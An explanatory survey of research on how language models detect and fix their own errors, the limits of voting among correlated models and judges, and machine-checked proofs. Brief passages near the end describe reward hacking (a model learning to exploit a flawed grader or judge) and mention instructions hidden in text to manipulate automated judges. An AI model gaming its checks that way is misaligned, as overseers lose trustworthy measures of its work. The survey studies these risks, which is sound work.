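Ortega and colleagues illustrate the difference with five slot machines. The best one pays out 75 percent of the time and the others 25 percent. The expert plays the best machine 60 percent of the time and each of the others 10 percent. Suppose the model tries machine 3 and wins nothing. The odds that machine 3 is the best, relative to each other machine, should fall to a third of what they were. If the model also counts its own choice as expert advice, it multiplies those odds by 0.6/0.1 = 6, so they end up at twice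 their original value. In three sample runs of 20 rounds, the model that made this mistake settled on a wrong machine twice. The corrected model was mostly playing the best machine by the end of all three.

Something similar can happen in conversation. People who write that a restaurant serves cheeseburgers usually know its menu, but a chatbot without access to the menu may guess "cheeseburgers" and then treat its own sentence as evidence about the restaurant. The problem is negligible if the prompt includes the menu, because the guess then adds no information.

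More demonstrations or a larger model would not remove the delusion, because the expert acted on information the model doesn't have. Foster and colleagues' guarantee for plain imitation doesn't apply here for the same reason. Ortega and colleagues solve this by letting the model act during training while an expert who has the hidden information says what it should have done. This resembles DAgger. Recorded demonstrations generally cannot replace the expert, because they don't show what would have happened after a different choice.

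## Can a language model find and fix its own mistakes?

In intrinsic self-correction, a language model revises its own answer with no outside information about whether that answer is right. Nearly all models fix some mistakes this way, but they also change right answers to wrong ones, and many models spoil more answers than they fix. Models trained with reinforcement learning to reason at length do better, largely because they catch mistakes while they are still working out the answer. Having them review the finished answer helps much less.

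### Early gains that depended on the answer key

In 2023, two widely copied methods suggested that models could improve by criticising themselves. In Self-Refine, a model comments on its own answer and rewrites it. In Reflexion, a model writes a note about a failed attempt before trying again. Later that year, Jie Huang and colleagues challenged the idea in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*.

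In *Correction and Corruption*, Reitich (2026) re-examines one of their tests, in which GPT-4 solved 191 of 200 school mathematics problems. After reviewing its answers once, it had only 183 right. In another version, the researchers used an answer key to pick out the wrong responses and had GPT-4 revise only those, so it could not spoil a right answer, and its score rose to 195. Without the key, GPT-4 must have spoiled at least eight right answers, and may have spoiled as many as 17 if it also repaired all nine wrong ones.

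*When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* (2024), a survey by Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues, found no earlier work in which a model corrected itself on general tasks using only feedback from a prompted language model. Self-correction did work with reliable outside feedback, after large-scale fine-tuning, and on a few tasks especially well suited to it, such as those where a model can split its answer into parts and check each one.

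*Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* (Tie, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) later retested the early methods on several models, with about 100 questions from each dataset, and reported more mixed results. Self-Refine raised the average score from 86.5 to 91.7 percent on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and from 18.6 to 40.7 percent on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. GPQA questions normally have four options, so the starting score was below the 25 percent expected from guessing, and part of that gain may reflect a poor first prompt. Reflexion lowered the GSM8K score to 67.6 percent without outside tools and raised it to 89.9 percent with them.

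### When does another round help?

Liu and Meng (2026), in *Self-Correction as Feedback Control*, describe repeated revision with a two-state model of the same form as the one for repairs between the steps of a task. If A_t is the share of answers that are right after t rounds, and each round repairs a share c of the wrong answers and breaks a share e of the right ones, then

A_{t+1} = (1 − e)·A_t + c·(1 − A_t)

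Accuracy rises when the repairs, c·(1 − A), outnumber the breakages, e·A. Rearranging gives the threshold:

c/e > A/(1 − A)

At 80 percent accuracy, the right-hand side is 0.8/0.2 = 4, so the correction rate must be more than four times the error-introduction rate. A model that repairs 20 percent of its wrong answers must therefore break less than 5 percent of its right ones. The table shows what happens on either side of that limit if the rates stay constant.

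| Right answers broken each round | Start (%) | After 1 round | After 3 | After 10 | In the long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 80 | 80.8 | 81.9 | 83.1 | 83.3 |
| 6% | 80 | 79.2 | 78.2 | 77.1 | 76.9 |

With repeated revision, accuracy approaches c/(c + e), and each round multiplies the remaining distance by 1 − c − e. The final level doesn't depend on the starting accuracy, so the process in the top row would raise a model from 50 percent to 83.3 percent and lower another from 95 percent to the same level. Reitich points out that the ratio c/e needed for revision to improve accuracy rises steeply with the model's current accuracy. It must exceed 3 at 75 percent accuracy and 19 at 95 percent. A model that is right 95 percent of the time and breaks 6 percent of its right answers loses accuracy even if it repairs every mistake.

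In *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, Zhang (2026) tested 29 open models on revising their own answers. Revising lowered accuracy for 20 of 28 models on BoolQ (yes-or-no questions about short passages), 10 of 28 on GSM8K, and 9 of 26 on a test of causal reasoning. The table applies the threshold to four of Zhang's cases.

| Model and test | Right before (%) | Wrong answers repaired (%) | Right answers broken (%) | c/e needed | c/e observed | Change (points) |
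|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3.1 32B, BoolQ | 85.8 | 20.7 | 1.4 | 6.1 | 14.5 | +1.7 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, BoolQ | 89.3 | 35.0 | 5.4 | 8.4 | 6.4 | −1.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill 14B, GSM8K | 79.5 | 48.1 | 4.2 | 3.9 | 11.5 | +6.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, GSM8K | 17.4 | 35.0 | 19.1 | 0.2 | 1.8 | +25.5 |

On BoolQ, the Llama model fixed a much larger share of its mistakes than OLMo did, but its accuracy still fell. The small Llama model's very large gain on GSM8K should be treated with caution, because its starting score of 17.4 percent is unusually low for that model. Zhang warns that such results can depend on how software extracts the answers and how much a model is allowed to write.

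The rates also depend on the prompt. Zhang gave 11 models five instructions to reconsider the same BoolQ answers, and all five lowered average accuracy. A neutral instruction lowered it least, while pressing the models to switch spoiled more correct answers than it fixed wrong ones. Liu and Meng found that telling GPT-4o-mini to verify before revising cut its error-introduction rate from 2 percent to zero and turned a loss of 6.2 points into a gain of 0.2.

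The rates also change over many rounds. *Reflection or Re-Generation?* (2026) tested up to five passes and found that almost nothing improved after the first. *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* reports that models get worse at recognising right answers the longer those answers stay in the loop. The threshold is therefore more useful for deciding whether to run one more round than for predicting the results of ten. To use it, a developer needs a sample of problems that have known answers and resemble those the model will face.

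### Tasks where a second look pays

*When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues, 2026) compared six kinds of task across five models. The clearest gains came on SAT problems, where the model must assign true or false to each variable to make a long logical formula true. Finding such an assignment can be very hard, but checking one only means going through the formula clause by clause. Revision raised Mistral Large's score from 34.6 to 65.0 percent, Claude Haiku 4.5's from 75.6 to 93.6 percent, and Gemini 3 Pro's from 97 to 100 percent.

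The results for Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite on BBEH, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, and HLE, an exam of expert-level questions, show that gains can come about in very different ways.

| Test | Before (%) | After (%) | Wrong answers repaired (%) | Right answers broken (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAT | 60.7 | 82.9 | 58 | 0.7 |
| BBEH, multiple choice | 42.0 | 47.8 | 27 | 23 |
| HLE, multiple choice | 16.5 | 23.5 | 19 | 52 |

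The model almost never changed a right answer on SAT problems, but on HLE it changed half of its right answers. Its HLE score rose only because it had so few right answers to begin with. The HLE result looks more like answering the questions again from scratch than like finding and fixing mistakes.

Stav and colleagues had two other language models rate how easy it was to check answers to each kind of question in BBEH. These ratings correlated at 0.65 with the average gain from revision. Revision helped little or made results worse on questions that were neither easy to check nor demanding to reason through, such as recommending a film. It failed differently in the word game Codenames, where Claude Haiku 4.5 replaced its clue in about 99 percent of turns, whether or not the clue was good. Its average score fell from 0.99 to 0.89.

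Revision also takes computing time that a developer could use for other things, such as sampling several answers and taking the most common one. Stav and colleagues did not compare revision with such alternatives, so their results show that it can beat a single attempt, but not that it is the best use of the extra time.

### Detection is weak, but so is repair

Li measured how often three older models found and fixed their own mistakes on 500 of the harder GSM8K problems. The percentages are shares of each model's wrong solutions.

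| Model | Wrong solutions | Detected (%) | Repaired without a hint (%) | Repaired with a hint (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Chat | 30 | 57 | 17 | 27 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 168 | 82 | 27 | 15 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 148 | 10 | 29 | 13 |

Claude 3 Haiku repaired more errors than it detected, probably because it solved the problem again when asked to correct its work. Each model generated its own hints, which named the step where the mistake supposedly was. A wrong hint could direct the model to a correct step, which may be why hints hurt the two weaker models.

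Li argues that stronger models make deeper errors, which are harder to repair. DeepSeek did repair the smallest share, five errors out of 30, but with so few errors the difference could be chance. The detection figures also leave out false alarms, because Li tested detection only on wrong solutions. A model that called every solution wrong would have scored 100 percent.

*How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (2026) measured error detection and correction on 3,500 trivia questions. The small model Qwen 2.5 7B confirmed 95 percent of its right answers but flagged only half of its wrong ones. When it changed a wrong answer, the new one was right 27 percent of the time. These figures imply that it changed about 51 of every 100 wrong answers and got about 14 of them right. Overall accuracy rose by 4.7 points.

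Language models can have trouble fixing a mistake even when they are told which answer is wrong. *Reflection or Re-Generation?* gave five models this information on a four-option test. All five were more accurate than with unaided reflection, but the gains ranged from only 1.1 points for DeepSeek-R1 to 7.4 for GPT-4o. A model that rules out its first choice and guesses among the other three would fix a third of its errors on average, so even a fair success rate here need not involve understanding the mistake. Locating errors more precisely can also help. *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* found that models could find their faulty steps when they wrote their reasoning as separate thoughts, though models can't always repair the errors they locate.

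### The blind spot

A model may know enough to fix an error and still leave it in place. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, tested for this by putting the same error in two places. In one version, the user's message contained the error and the model replied to it. In the other, the error appeared at the end of the model's own unfinished response, and the model continued from there. The errors ranged from wrong answers to trivial sums to faulty steps in longer solutions. Tsui defines the self-correction blind spot as

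1 − (accuracy with the error in the model's text)/(accuracy with the error in the user's text)

A blind spot of zero means the model does equally well in both cases, and a blind spot of 100 percent means it never recovers from an error in its own text. The average was 64.5 percent across 14 open models without special training in reasoning, and Claude Sonnet 4 had a blind spot of 41.4 percent.

Tsui traces this to the examples models learn from. Most examples in ordinary instruction data contain no words such as "wait" or "however", which often introduce a correction. In two large collections of text written by reasoning models, the typical example contained 30 such words in one collection and 170 in the other. Adding "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3 percent on average. It raised DeepSeek-V3's accuracy from 56.7 to 90.2 percent, close to the 90.8 percent of R1, the corresponding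 reasoning model.

Tsui also compared the internal activity of two small models in the two versions. The difference was similar across datasets, and shifting a model's activity towards its state when the error came from the user led to more repairs. The word "Wait" also increased repairs but did not cause that shift, so there seem to be at least two mechanisms. Moving the error to the user's message also starts a new turn, which may prompt the model to assess what came before. The experiment therefore does not show that models recognise text as their own and trust it more.

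The 64.5 percent figure is a poor guide to how many everyday mistakes a model could fix. When Tsui showed models errors they had really made, as if a user had written them, they caught only 4.3 to 10.8 percent. They may have missed the rest because they lacked the necessary knowledge. Every problem in the main test contained an error, so the test couldn't measure how many right answers models would change to wrong ones after the word "Wait".

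### Resistance to good feedback

A model may not fix its mistake even when it receives an accurate explanation of what went wrong. *Feedback Friction* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested this under nearly ideal conditions. When a solver model failed a problem, GPT-4.1 mini explained the mistake without revealing the answer. GPT-4.1 mini had the correct answer and, where one existed, the full solution. The solver then tried again, up to ten times, and could see all its earlier attempts and the feedback.

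The solvers, which included Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Llama 4, improved quickly for two to four rounds and then levelled off. None reached the score it would have achieved if it had used all the sound feedback. On the AIME competition, the best models fell 15 to 25 percent short of that score. Detailed feedback still helped far more than being told only that the answer was wrong, and raised Llama 4 Maverick's final AIME score by 26.7 points to 73.3 percent. The models did worst on an invented arithmetic that applied base-16 rules to ordinary numbers, with none scoring above 20 percent.

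Jiang and colleagues used another model, o4-mini, to classify the problems that Claude 3.7 never solved by the cause of failure. o4-mini attributed 62.8 to 100 percent of them to Claude's failure to use clear and accurate feedback, depending on the dataset and whether Claude used extended reasoning. It attributed most of the rest to poor feedback. Human annotators agreed with o4-mini on 96 percent of a sample.

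It is unclear why some problems resist feedback. None of the models' confidence, their likely familiarity with the subject or the number of reasoning steps predicted which problems would do so, and different models got stuck on different problems. On multiple-choice questions, the models often returned to one or two options that the feedback had already ruled out. The researchers then had the solver generate 25 answers at a time and discarded any it had already tried. This helped, but a gap remained. The growing record of failed attempts may contribute, since past errors in a model's context can make new ones more likely.

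### Why planted mistakes are poor practice

Prompting relies on abilities a model already has, so researchers have also tried to train models to correct themselves. In 2024, Aviral Kumar and colleagues used reinforcement learning to do this in a method called SCoRe. They also showed that training on a fixed collection of corrections can fail because the mistakes in the collection differ from those the model makes after training.

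Wu, Kapur and colleagues (2025), in *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models*, tested whether ordinary supervised training could teach self-correction with less compute. They trained three small models on worked solutions to four-digit multiplications and 4-by-4 Sudoku puzzles. They inserted one to four mistakes into a fifth of the solutions, and followed each mistake with a note that it was wrong and the correct step. They excluded the mistakes from the loss, so the models were trained to recognise and correct them but not to make them.

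The planted mistakes looked realistic. In 10,000 tries, the program that generated them exactly reproduced at least 95 percent of a sample of real multiplication errors. The researchers then compared how the models responded to new planted mistakes and to real mistakes made by the same base models after training only on correct solutions.

| Model and task | Planted mistakes recognised (%) | Real mistakes recognised (%) |
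|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, Sudoku | 94 | 8 |
| Gemma 3, multiplication | 83 | 20 |
| Qwen2.5, multiplication | 100 | 78 |

In the last case, Qwen repaired 99 percent of planted mistakes but only 40 percent of real ones. Sometimes it wrote that it had made a mistake and then repeated the same wrong step. Overall accuracy rose by less than 5 points on multiplication and by about 10 points on Sudoku for two of the three models.

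A model's own mistakes are harder to fix than planted ones, as an extreme example shows. Suppose a solution has 20 steps, and a model always gets the same 19 right and the other one wrong. A mistake planted at random falls on one of the 19 easy steps 95 percent of the time, and the model can fix it by redoing the step. The model's own mistake is always on the remaining step, and redoing that step gives the same wrong result. So practice on planted mistakes mostly teaches a model to repair steps it could already do.

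Wu and colleagues borrowed the technique from self-driving cars, where engineers shift the camera's position in training so that the car learns to steer back into its lane. A car that has drifted left needs to steer right regardless of why it drifted, but when a model retries a calculation, whatever made it miscalculate is usually still there.

Reinforcement learning gives a model practice on its own mistakes. When a model is rewarded for correct final answers, some of the rewarded solutions contain a mistake it often makes, followed by a successful repair, so such repairs become more common. These solutions are on-policy data, meaning the model produced them itself, and they help for the same reason that an expert's labels for a car's own wrong turns do. A model trained this way can later correct itself without outside help, but only because the rewards in training depended on known correct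 answers.

The same distinction limits what we can conclude from a supervised experiment by Tsui. Tsui trained Llama 3.1 8B on 5,306 examples of reasoning that contained corrections, which reduced the model's blind spot by 76 percent. But Tsui measured this on planted errors, and the results of Wu and colleagues suggest that much of the improvement might not carry over to errors the model makes itself.

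Another reinforcement-learning method, *S²R* (2025), trains a model to check its answers as well as correct them. In tests, Llama 3.1 8B judged solutions correctly 80.1 percent of the time when it solved the problem again, compared with 65.7 percent when it looked over the existing solution. Models tended to solve the problem again even when told not to. Solving again works well for catching slips, but a model that misunderstands the question the first time is likely to misunderstand it the second time too.

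### Spontaneous repair

Reasoning models often correct themselves without being asked. In Tsui's tests, they were usually only slightly worse at recovering from errors in their own text than from errors in the user's, and sometimes slightly better. R1 also recovered from most of the errors that Silver and colleagues planted in its solutions. Their results for another reasoning model, QwQ, suggest that this ability can be fragile. QwQ solved 66.4 percent of school mathematics problems when the error was in an opening it had written itself, but only 24.0 percent when another model had written the opening. Silver and colleagues suggest that QwQ's self-checking depends on a familiar writing style. Models without special reasoning training also sometimes stopped to correct a figure, but much less reliably.

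These findings are compatible with the failures Jie Huang and colleagues reported, because GPT-4 was reviewing finished answers, while R1 and QwQ were repairing errors planted in unfinished ones. A reasoning model may also have fixed its easier mistakes by the time it answers, leaving the harder ones for a later review.

Recent models still get uneven results from reviewing their finished answers. Liu and Meng found that revision raised accuracy by 3.4 points for o3-mini and 0.6 points for Claude Opus 4.6, but made no difference for o4-mini and lowered accuracy for GPT-5. *Agent-Guided Process Verification for Mathematical Self-Correction* (2026) tested four models on problems hard enough that they got only 42 percent right at first. Self-Refine corrected 17.3 percent of their wrong answers and made 4.5 percent of their right answers wrong, raising accuracy to 50.3 percent. It corrected only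 10 percent of GPT-5.6 Luna's wrong answers.

*SIRIS* (2026) examined a task closer to research, in which models must judge whether errors in a simulation invalidate a recommendation based on it. When GPT-5.6 Sol reviewed its judgments, it corrected 31 and introduced 10 errors, gaining 12 points. GPT-5.6 Terra corrected 17 and introduced 15, gaining one point. The newer GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol improved mainly by restoring valid recommendations they had wrongly abandoned at first.

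Agents sometimes have an advantage over a model rereading its own text, because their mistakes can have visible effects, unlike a faulty line in a finished proof. *When to Intervene?* (2026) describes a web agent that was searching for a flight and selected the browser's address bar instead of the departure field. It typed "SEA" there, recognised the problem one step later, and eventually reopened the airline's site to continue. Nobody helped the agent, which probably noticed its mistake because the browser showed where the text had gone.

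## Can redundancy and independent checks correct a learned system's errors?

In 1956, the mathematician John von Neumann proved that unreliable parts can form a reliable machine if each part fails rarely enough and the parts fail independently. His simplest design runs three copies of a circuit and passes on whichever result at least two of them give. Suppose each copy is wrong with probability η, and the part that counts the votes fails with probability ε. The output is then wrong with probability

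η′ = ε + (1 − 2ε)(3η² − 2η³)

If the copies fail 10 percent of the time and the vote counter fails 1 percent of the time, the output is wrong 3.7 percent of the time. Building three of these voted circuits and voting again on their outputs lowers the error rate to 1.4 percent, and further layers bring it close to 1.03 percent. The error rate cannot fall below 1 percent, because nothing checks the last vote counter.

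Voting is attractive for learned systems because it doesn't require anyone to know the right answer, but models that learned from much the same text may not fail independently.

### Three voters and a shared mistake

Suppose three models each answer 90 percent of questions correctly and err independently. All three are right with probability 0.9³ = 0.729, and exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.9² × 0.1 = 0.243, so the majority is right 97.2 percent of the time. Now suppose all three make the same mistake on 5 percent of questions, perhaps because they learned it from the same web pages, and err independently on the rest. If each model is still right 90 percent of the time overall, the majority is right only 94.2 percent of the time.

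| Models voting | Independent errors (% right) | Same mistake on 5% of questions (% right) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90 | 90 |
| 3 | 97.2 | 94.2 |
| 9 | 99.9 | 95.0 |

More voters remove the independent errors, but no number of them gets past 95 percent.

### How often do different models make the same mistake?

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared hundreds of models on multiple-choice questions. On a leaderboard of 71 models, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, whereas random choice would give 33 percent. On a second leaderboard, with 349 models, the figures were 42 and 13 percent. Models from the same company shared more errors. So did more accurate models, even when different companies had built them.

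A majority vote can be less accurate than the best single model when the models make the same mistakes. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 percent of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 percent. For 98.4 percent of the questions, at least one model answered correctly, but the models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87 percent of the time on average.

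Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, expresses the loss as a number of independent votes:

n_eff = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

Here k is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation between their errors, which is 0 for independent errors and 1 for identical ones. Kohli had nine models from seven families judge whether one sentence follows from another. Their errors had a correlation of 0.391, so the nine votes were equivalent to 9/4.13, or 2.18, independent votes. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be equivalent to only 1/0.391, or 2.6, independent judges.

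The majority vote of the nine judges was right on 72.0 percent of 1,000 items, barely better than the best single judge at 71.8 percent. In a simulation with independent judges, the majority was right on about 94 percent. All nine judges were wrong on 51 items, and their unanimous verdicts were right only 90.9 percent of the time. Kohli took the majority view of 100 people as the right answer and deliberately included many items on which people disagree, so some of the shared errors may be reasonable readings.

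That doubt applies less to mathematics problems. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, gave 330 of them to 67 models from 21 providers, and every model failed on the same 17 (5.2 percent). Voting, or any other method that selects one of the models' answers, would therefore get those 17 wrong.

Chen also proves that the correlation between pairs of models does not determine this limit. Suppose three models each fail two of four questions, and every pair fails together on exactly one, which fixes the pairwise correlations. If all three fail together on one question and each fails alone on one of the others, a majority vote gets three questions right. If each pair's shared failure falls on a different question, the vote gets only one right, even though at least one model answers each question correctly.

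### Does a checker from another company help?

Developers often have a model from one family check a model from another, hoping that the two will fail differently. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, tested this with 15 open models and five sets of true and false claims. They measured false agreement, the share of false claims that both members of a pair accept:

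FA = p₁p₂ + ρ·√(p₁(1 − p₁))·√(p₂(1 − p₂))

p₁ and p₂ are the shares that each accepts, and ρ is the correlation between their errors. Suppose both accept 30 percent of false claims. A correlation of 0.36 gives false agreement of 16.6 percent, and lowering the correlation to 0.26 reduces it to 14.5 percent. If the outside checker is slightly less accurate and accepts 35 percent of false claims, false agreement goes back up to 16.2 percent.

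Gorbett and colleagues found about as little benefit in practice. When they read the models' judgments from their internal activity, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 but reduced false agreement only from 9.8 to 8.9 percent. When they read the activity another way, such pairing raised false agreement from 8.4 to 8.9 percent.

One method can prove, without an answer key, that two models share an error. Researchers gave models pairs of claims of which exactly one is true, such as "sixty-one is smaller than seventy-two" and the same claim with "larger". If two models each accept both claims in a pair, they share an error, because both have accepted the false one. The method misses cases where both models accept only the false claim, because those answers are as consistent as correct ones.

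Variety among models can still help when developers select for it. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) compares groups of models chosen for their diversity with other, equally capable groups. The diverse groups gave fewer wrong answers on all ten benchmarks, though the difference was only 0.2 per 100 questions on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions. On Humanity's Last Exam, they gave 4.3 fewer wrong answers and 1.2 fewer right ones per 100 questions, leaving 5.5 more unanswered. A vote that produces no answer is useful if a person can then review the question. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that committees of models made automated judging harder to manipulate through instructions hidden in the text.

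### Do judges favour their own answers?

A model that grades answers may choose its own over a better one because it favors its own work, or because it couldn't solve the question and can't tell a good answer from a bad one. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) separated these explanations in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*. They took questions on which the judge's own answer was worse than a competitor's, then replaced the judge's answer with an equally poor one from a third model.

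On a reading test, Llama 3.1 8B showed no bias towards its own answers. It favoured its own worse answer with an average probability of 33.5 percent, but the figure for other models' poor answers was 7.6 points higher. Gemma 2 9B did show a bias on open-ended instructions, favouring its own poor answers by 22.9 points more than other models'.

Authorship labels can themselves bias LLM judges. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) found no self-preference when judges did not know who had made a selection. Judges raised their scores for selections labelled as their own and lowered them for selections labelled as another's, regardless of who had made them. Hiding authorship is therefore an easy precaution.

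Using one model to judge another does not remove the effect of shared mistakes. In tests by Kim and colleagues, judge models graded other models against their own answers, so they marked a wrong answer as right whenever they had made the same mistake. They overrated models weaker than themselves, especially those from the same company. They also underrated stronger models, because they marked right answers as wrong on questions they had got wrong themselves.

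### A million steps without an error

These votes were on whole answers, whereas *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) used voting at every step of a long task. The task was the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one disk at a time, never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 2²⁰ − 1 = 1,048,575 moves. A model that made one mistake in every thousand moves would have practically no chance of finishing.

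For each move, the researchers made several separate calls to GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model. Each call received the strategy, the current position of the disks and the previous move, and returned the next move and the new position. The program collected answers until one was three votes ahead of every other, then passed the winning position to the next step. It discarded answers that were badly formatted or longer than 750 tokens, because such answers often came with confused reasoning.

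If each vote is right with probability p, independently of the others, and there is only one competing wrong answer, the right one reaches a lead of k first with probability

1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k)

Raising this to the power of 1,048,575 gives the chance of completing the puzzle without an error.

| Lead required | One wrong vote in 100 | One wrong vote in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | almost 0 | almost 0 |
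| 2 | almost 0 | 35% |
| 3 | 34% | 99.9% |
| 4 | 98.9% | almost 100% |

The required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so much longer tasks need few extra votes. In the actual run, the system made every move correctly. One step took 18 rounds of voting, which shows that the errors were not perfectly independent.

The puzzle suits this method unusually well. The researchers supplied the strategy, so the model never had to plan. Each step depends only on the current position of the disks, and the steps are almost equally easy. The correct moves were also known in advance, so the researchers could measure the error rate on sample steps and use it to choose the lead. Few office or research tasks come already divided into steps like these. Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge this and regard finding a suitable division as an open problem.

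Pushkin and Abbé (2026) show in *LEAD* that voting on each move can fail when a few steps are much harder than the rest. Their puzzle, Checkers Jumping, involves swapping two rows of pieces by sliding and jumping. With voting, GPT-5.2 solved a 224-move version in every run and a 288-move version in 96 percent of runs, but it never solved the 255-move version, where it got some steps wrong more than half the time.

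Extra votes make an error more likely on such a step. If the right move gets 40 percent of the votes and a single wrong move gets the rest, the right move wins 23 percent of the time when the winner needs a lead of three votes, and less than 2 percent when it needs a lead of ten. When votes disagreed, Pushkin and Abbé had the model work out eight moves at a time, starting from both the current position and the previous one, and combined the results. With this method, GPT-5.2 solved the 255-move version every time. The hard steps also differed between models, so a mixed group might do better than repeated votes from one model.

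### Ranking the checks

A verifier can reject an answer that every model gives. Chen and colleagues rank verifiers by reliability in their survey of recursive self-improvement. The table lists each kind in that order, with its main weakness.

| Check | Main weakness |
|---|---|
| Proof checker | It covers only exact statements, and the statement may be the wrong one |
| Tests and experiments | They cover only some cases, and measurements can be noisy |
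| Learned judge | It has errors of its own, which a model can learn to exploit |
| Self-assessment | It tends to share the errors it is supposed to find |

The first two rows can differ greatly in reliability. A program that fails on one input in a thousand passes 100 random tests about 90 percent of the time, whereas a proof covers every input that its statement includes. But the more reliable checks apply to fewer tasks. For example, a proof checker cannot grade an essay as a judge model can.

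Chen and colleagues call the link between reliable checks and successful self-improvement a qualitative pattern, "not a measured law". In one experiment they cite, models from three providers criticised and revised their own text for ten rounds, and the amount of change per round fell by 55 percent. After a single outside check in the third round, the revisions grew larger again. This supports the value of outside information, but the experiment measured how much the text changed, not whether it improved.

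The check may not explain the whole pattern. Proof checkers exist only in fields with exact rules, where it is also easy to produce new problems and to prove that a system has improved. Evidence that a system had got better at writing essays might be much weaker. A controlled test would give the same model the same tasks and vary only the quality of the check.

The ranking also leaves out where a check came from. If a model misunderstands a request and then writes both the program and its tests, the program may pass every test. Li and colleagues, whose retrained judge drifted, put more weight on whether a check stays fixed while the model changes. They argue that a judge with fixed written criteria can keep a training loop from drifting.

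### Proofs that a machine can check

The Riemann hypothesis, stated in 1859, concerns the zeta function, whose zeros are closely tied to the distribution of prime numbers. It states that all the zeros except a simple, well-understood set have a real part of one half. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof found with Claude, the company's model. The proof has 17 million lines, far too many for a person to check by hand.

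Alpöge released it in Lean, a language that breaks an argument into steps small enough for a short program, called the kernel, to check against fixed rules. Kleppmann (2025) points out in *Prediction* that it doesn't matter if a model writes nonsense in such a language, because the checker rejects it and the model has to try again.

The Lean community certified the proof within a day. The Lean community blog's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that dozens of people compiled the code and obtained the same proof file, which several checkers then accepted. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that the checkers included two kernels written independently of Lean's own. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, confirmed that the theorems use no axioms beyond Lean's three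 standard ones.

This is the kind of redundancy von Neumann needed. Different people wrote the checkers in different programming languages, so a bug in one is unlikely to recur in the others. The checks establish that the proof is correct but don't show why it works. Rubinstein's guide for human readers had reached 265 pages by November 22 and still lacked written-out proofs of thirteen intermediate claims.

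Claude has also written proofs about ordinary software. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports proofs, produced with the company Theorem, of security properties for 123 open-source libraries. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the proofs cover 239 small programs that normally test a library for crashes by feeding it random inputs. The proofs show that these programs finish without a crash or memory error on any input under 64 megabytes.

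The guarantee applies to a mathematical model of one type of processor and operating system. It also does not ensure that the output is correct, so an image decoder that returned a blank picture for every file could satisfy it.

### The right proof of the wrong statement

A proof checker can confirm that a proof establishes a given statement, but not that the statement expresses what people meant. Suppose a developer wants a program to sort a list but specifies only that the output must be in order. A program that always returns an empty list meets this specification, and a checker will accept a proof that it does.

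For the Riemann hypothesis, the risk was small because mathematicians had written and examined the formal statement beforehand. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025) describes the project that added the statement to Mathlib, Lean's shared library. The project also proved Dirichlet's theorem, a classical result about prime numbers, so a serious mistake in the underlying definitions is less likely. After the release, two separate tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matched Mathlib's statement exactly.

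Alpöge's release also proves related results about a wider family of functions, and it supplies those statements itself. Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines* checks them clause by clause and finds that two depend on a strict inequality. Without it, they would cover genuine zeros that lie elsewhere and would be false. A mistake of that kind would have made a proof impossible, but mistakes that make a statement weaker than intended are more dangerous, because the proof succeeds and nothing looks wrong.

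Simpler checks can also measure the wrong thing. Chen first graded multiple-choice answers with a program that looked for the first letter in each response. It gave inaccurate scores to models that wrote long responses, and one score was 26 points off the model's true accuracy. Chen found the fault and regraded everything, but a model trained against the first grader would have learned to get high scores from it.

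### When training spoils the check

A check that works well on ordinary answers can fail once a system searches for answers that pass it. Suppose 30 percent of a model's answers are right and get a high score. One answer in 1,000 is wrong but gets the highest score by exploiting a flaw in the checker. The rest get low scores. If a developer samples n answers and keeps the one with the highest score, the probability that it is right is 0.999^n − 0.699^n.

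| Answers sampled | Chance that the chosen answer is right |
|---|---|
| 1 | 30% |
| 10 | 96% |
| 100 | 90% |
| 1,000 | 37% |

The average score rises all the way down the table, so a developer who watches only the score sees steady progress.

Leo Gao and colleagues measured this effect in 2022 for reward models, which are networks trained to predict how people would rate an answer. They used one large reward model as a stand-in for human judgment and trained smaller ones to imitate it. When they selected answers with the smaller models, true quality followed the curve

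d(α − βd)

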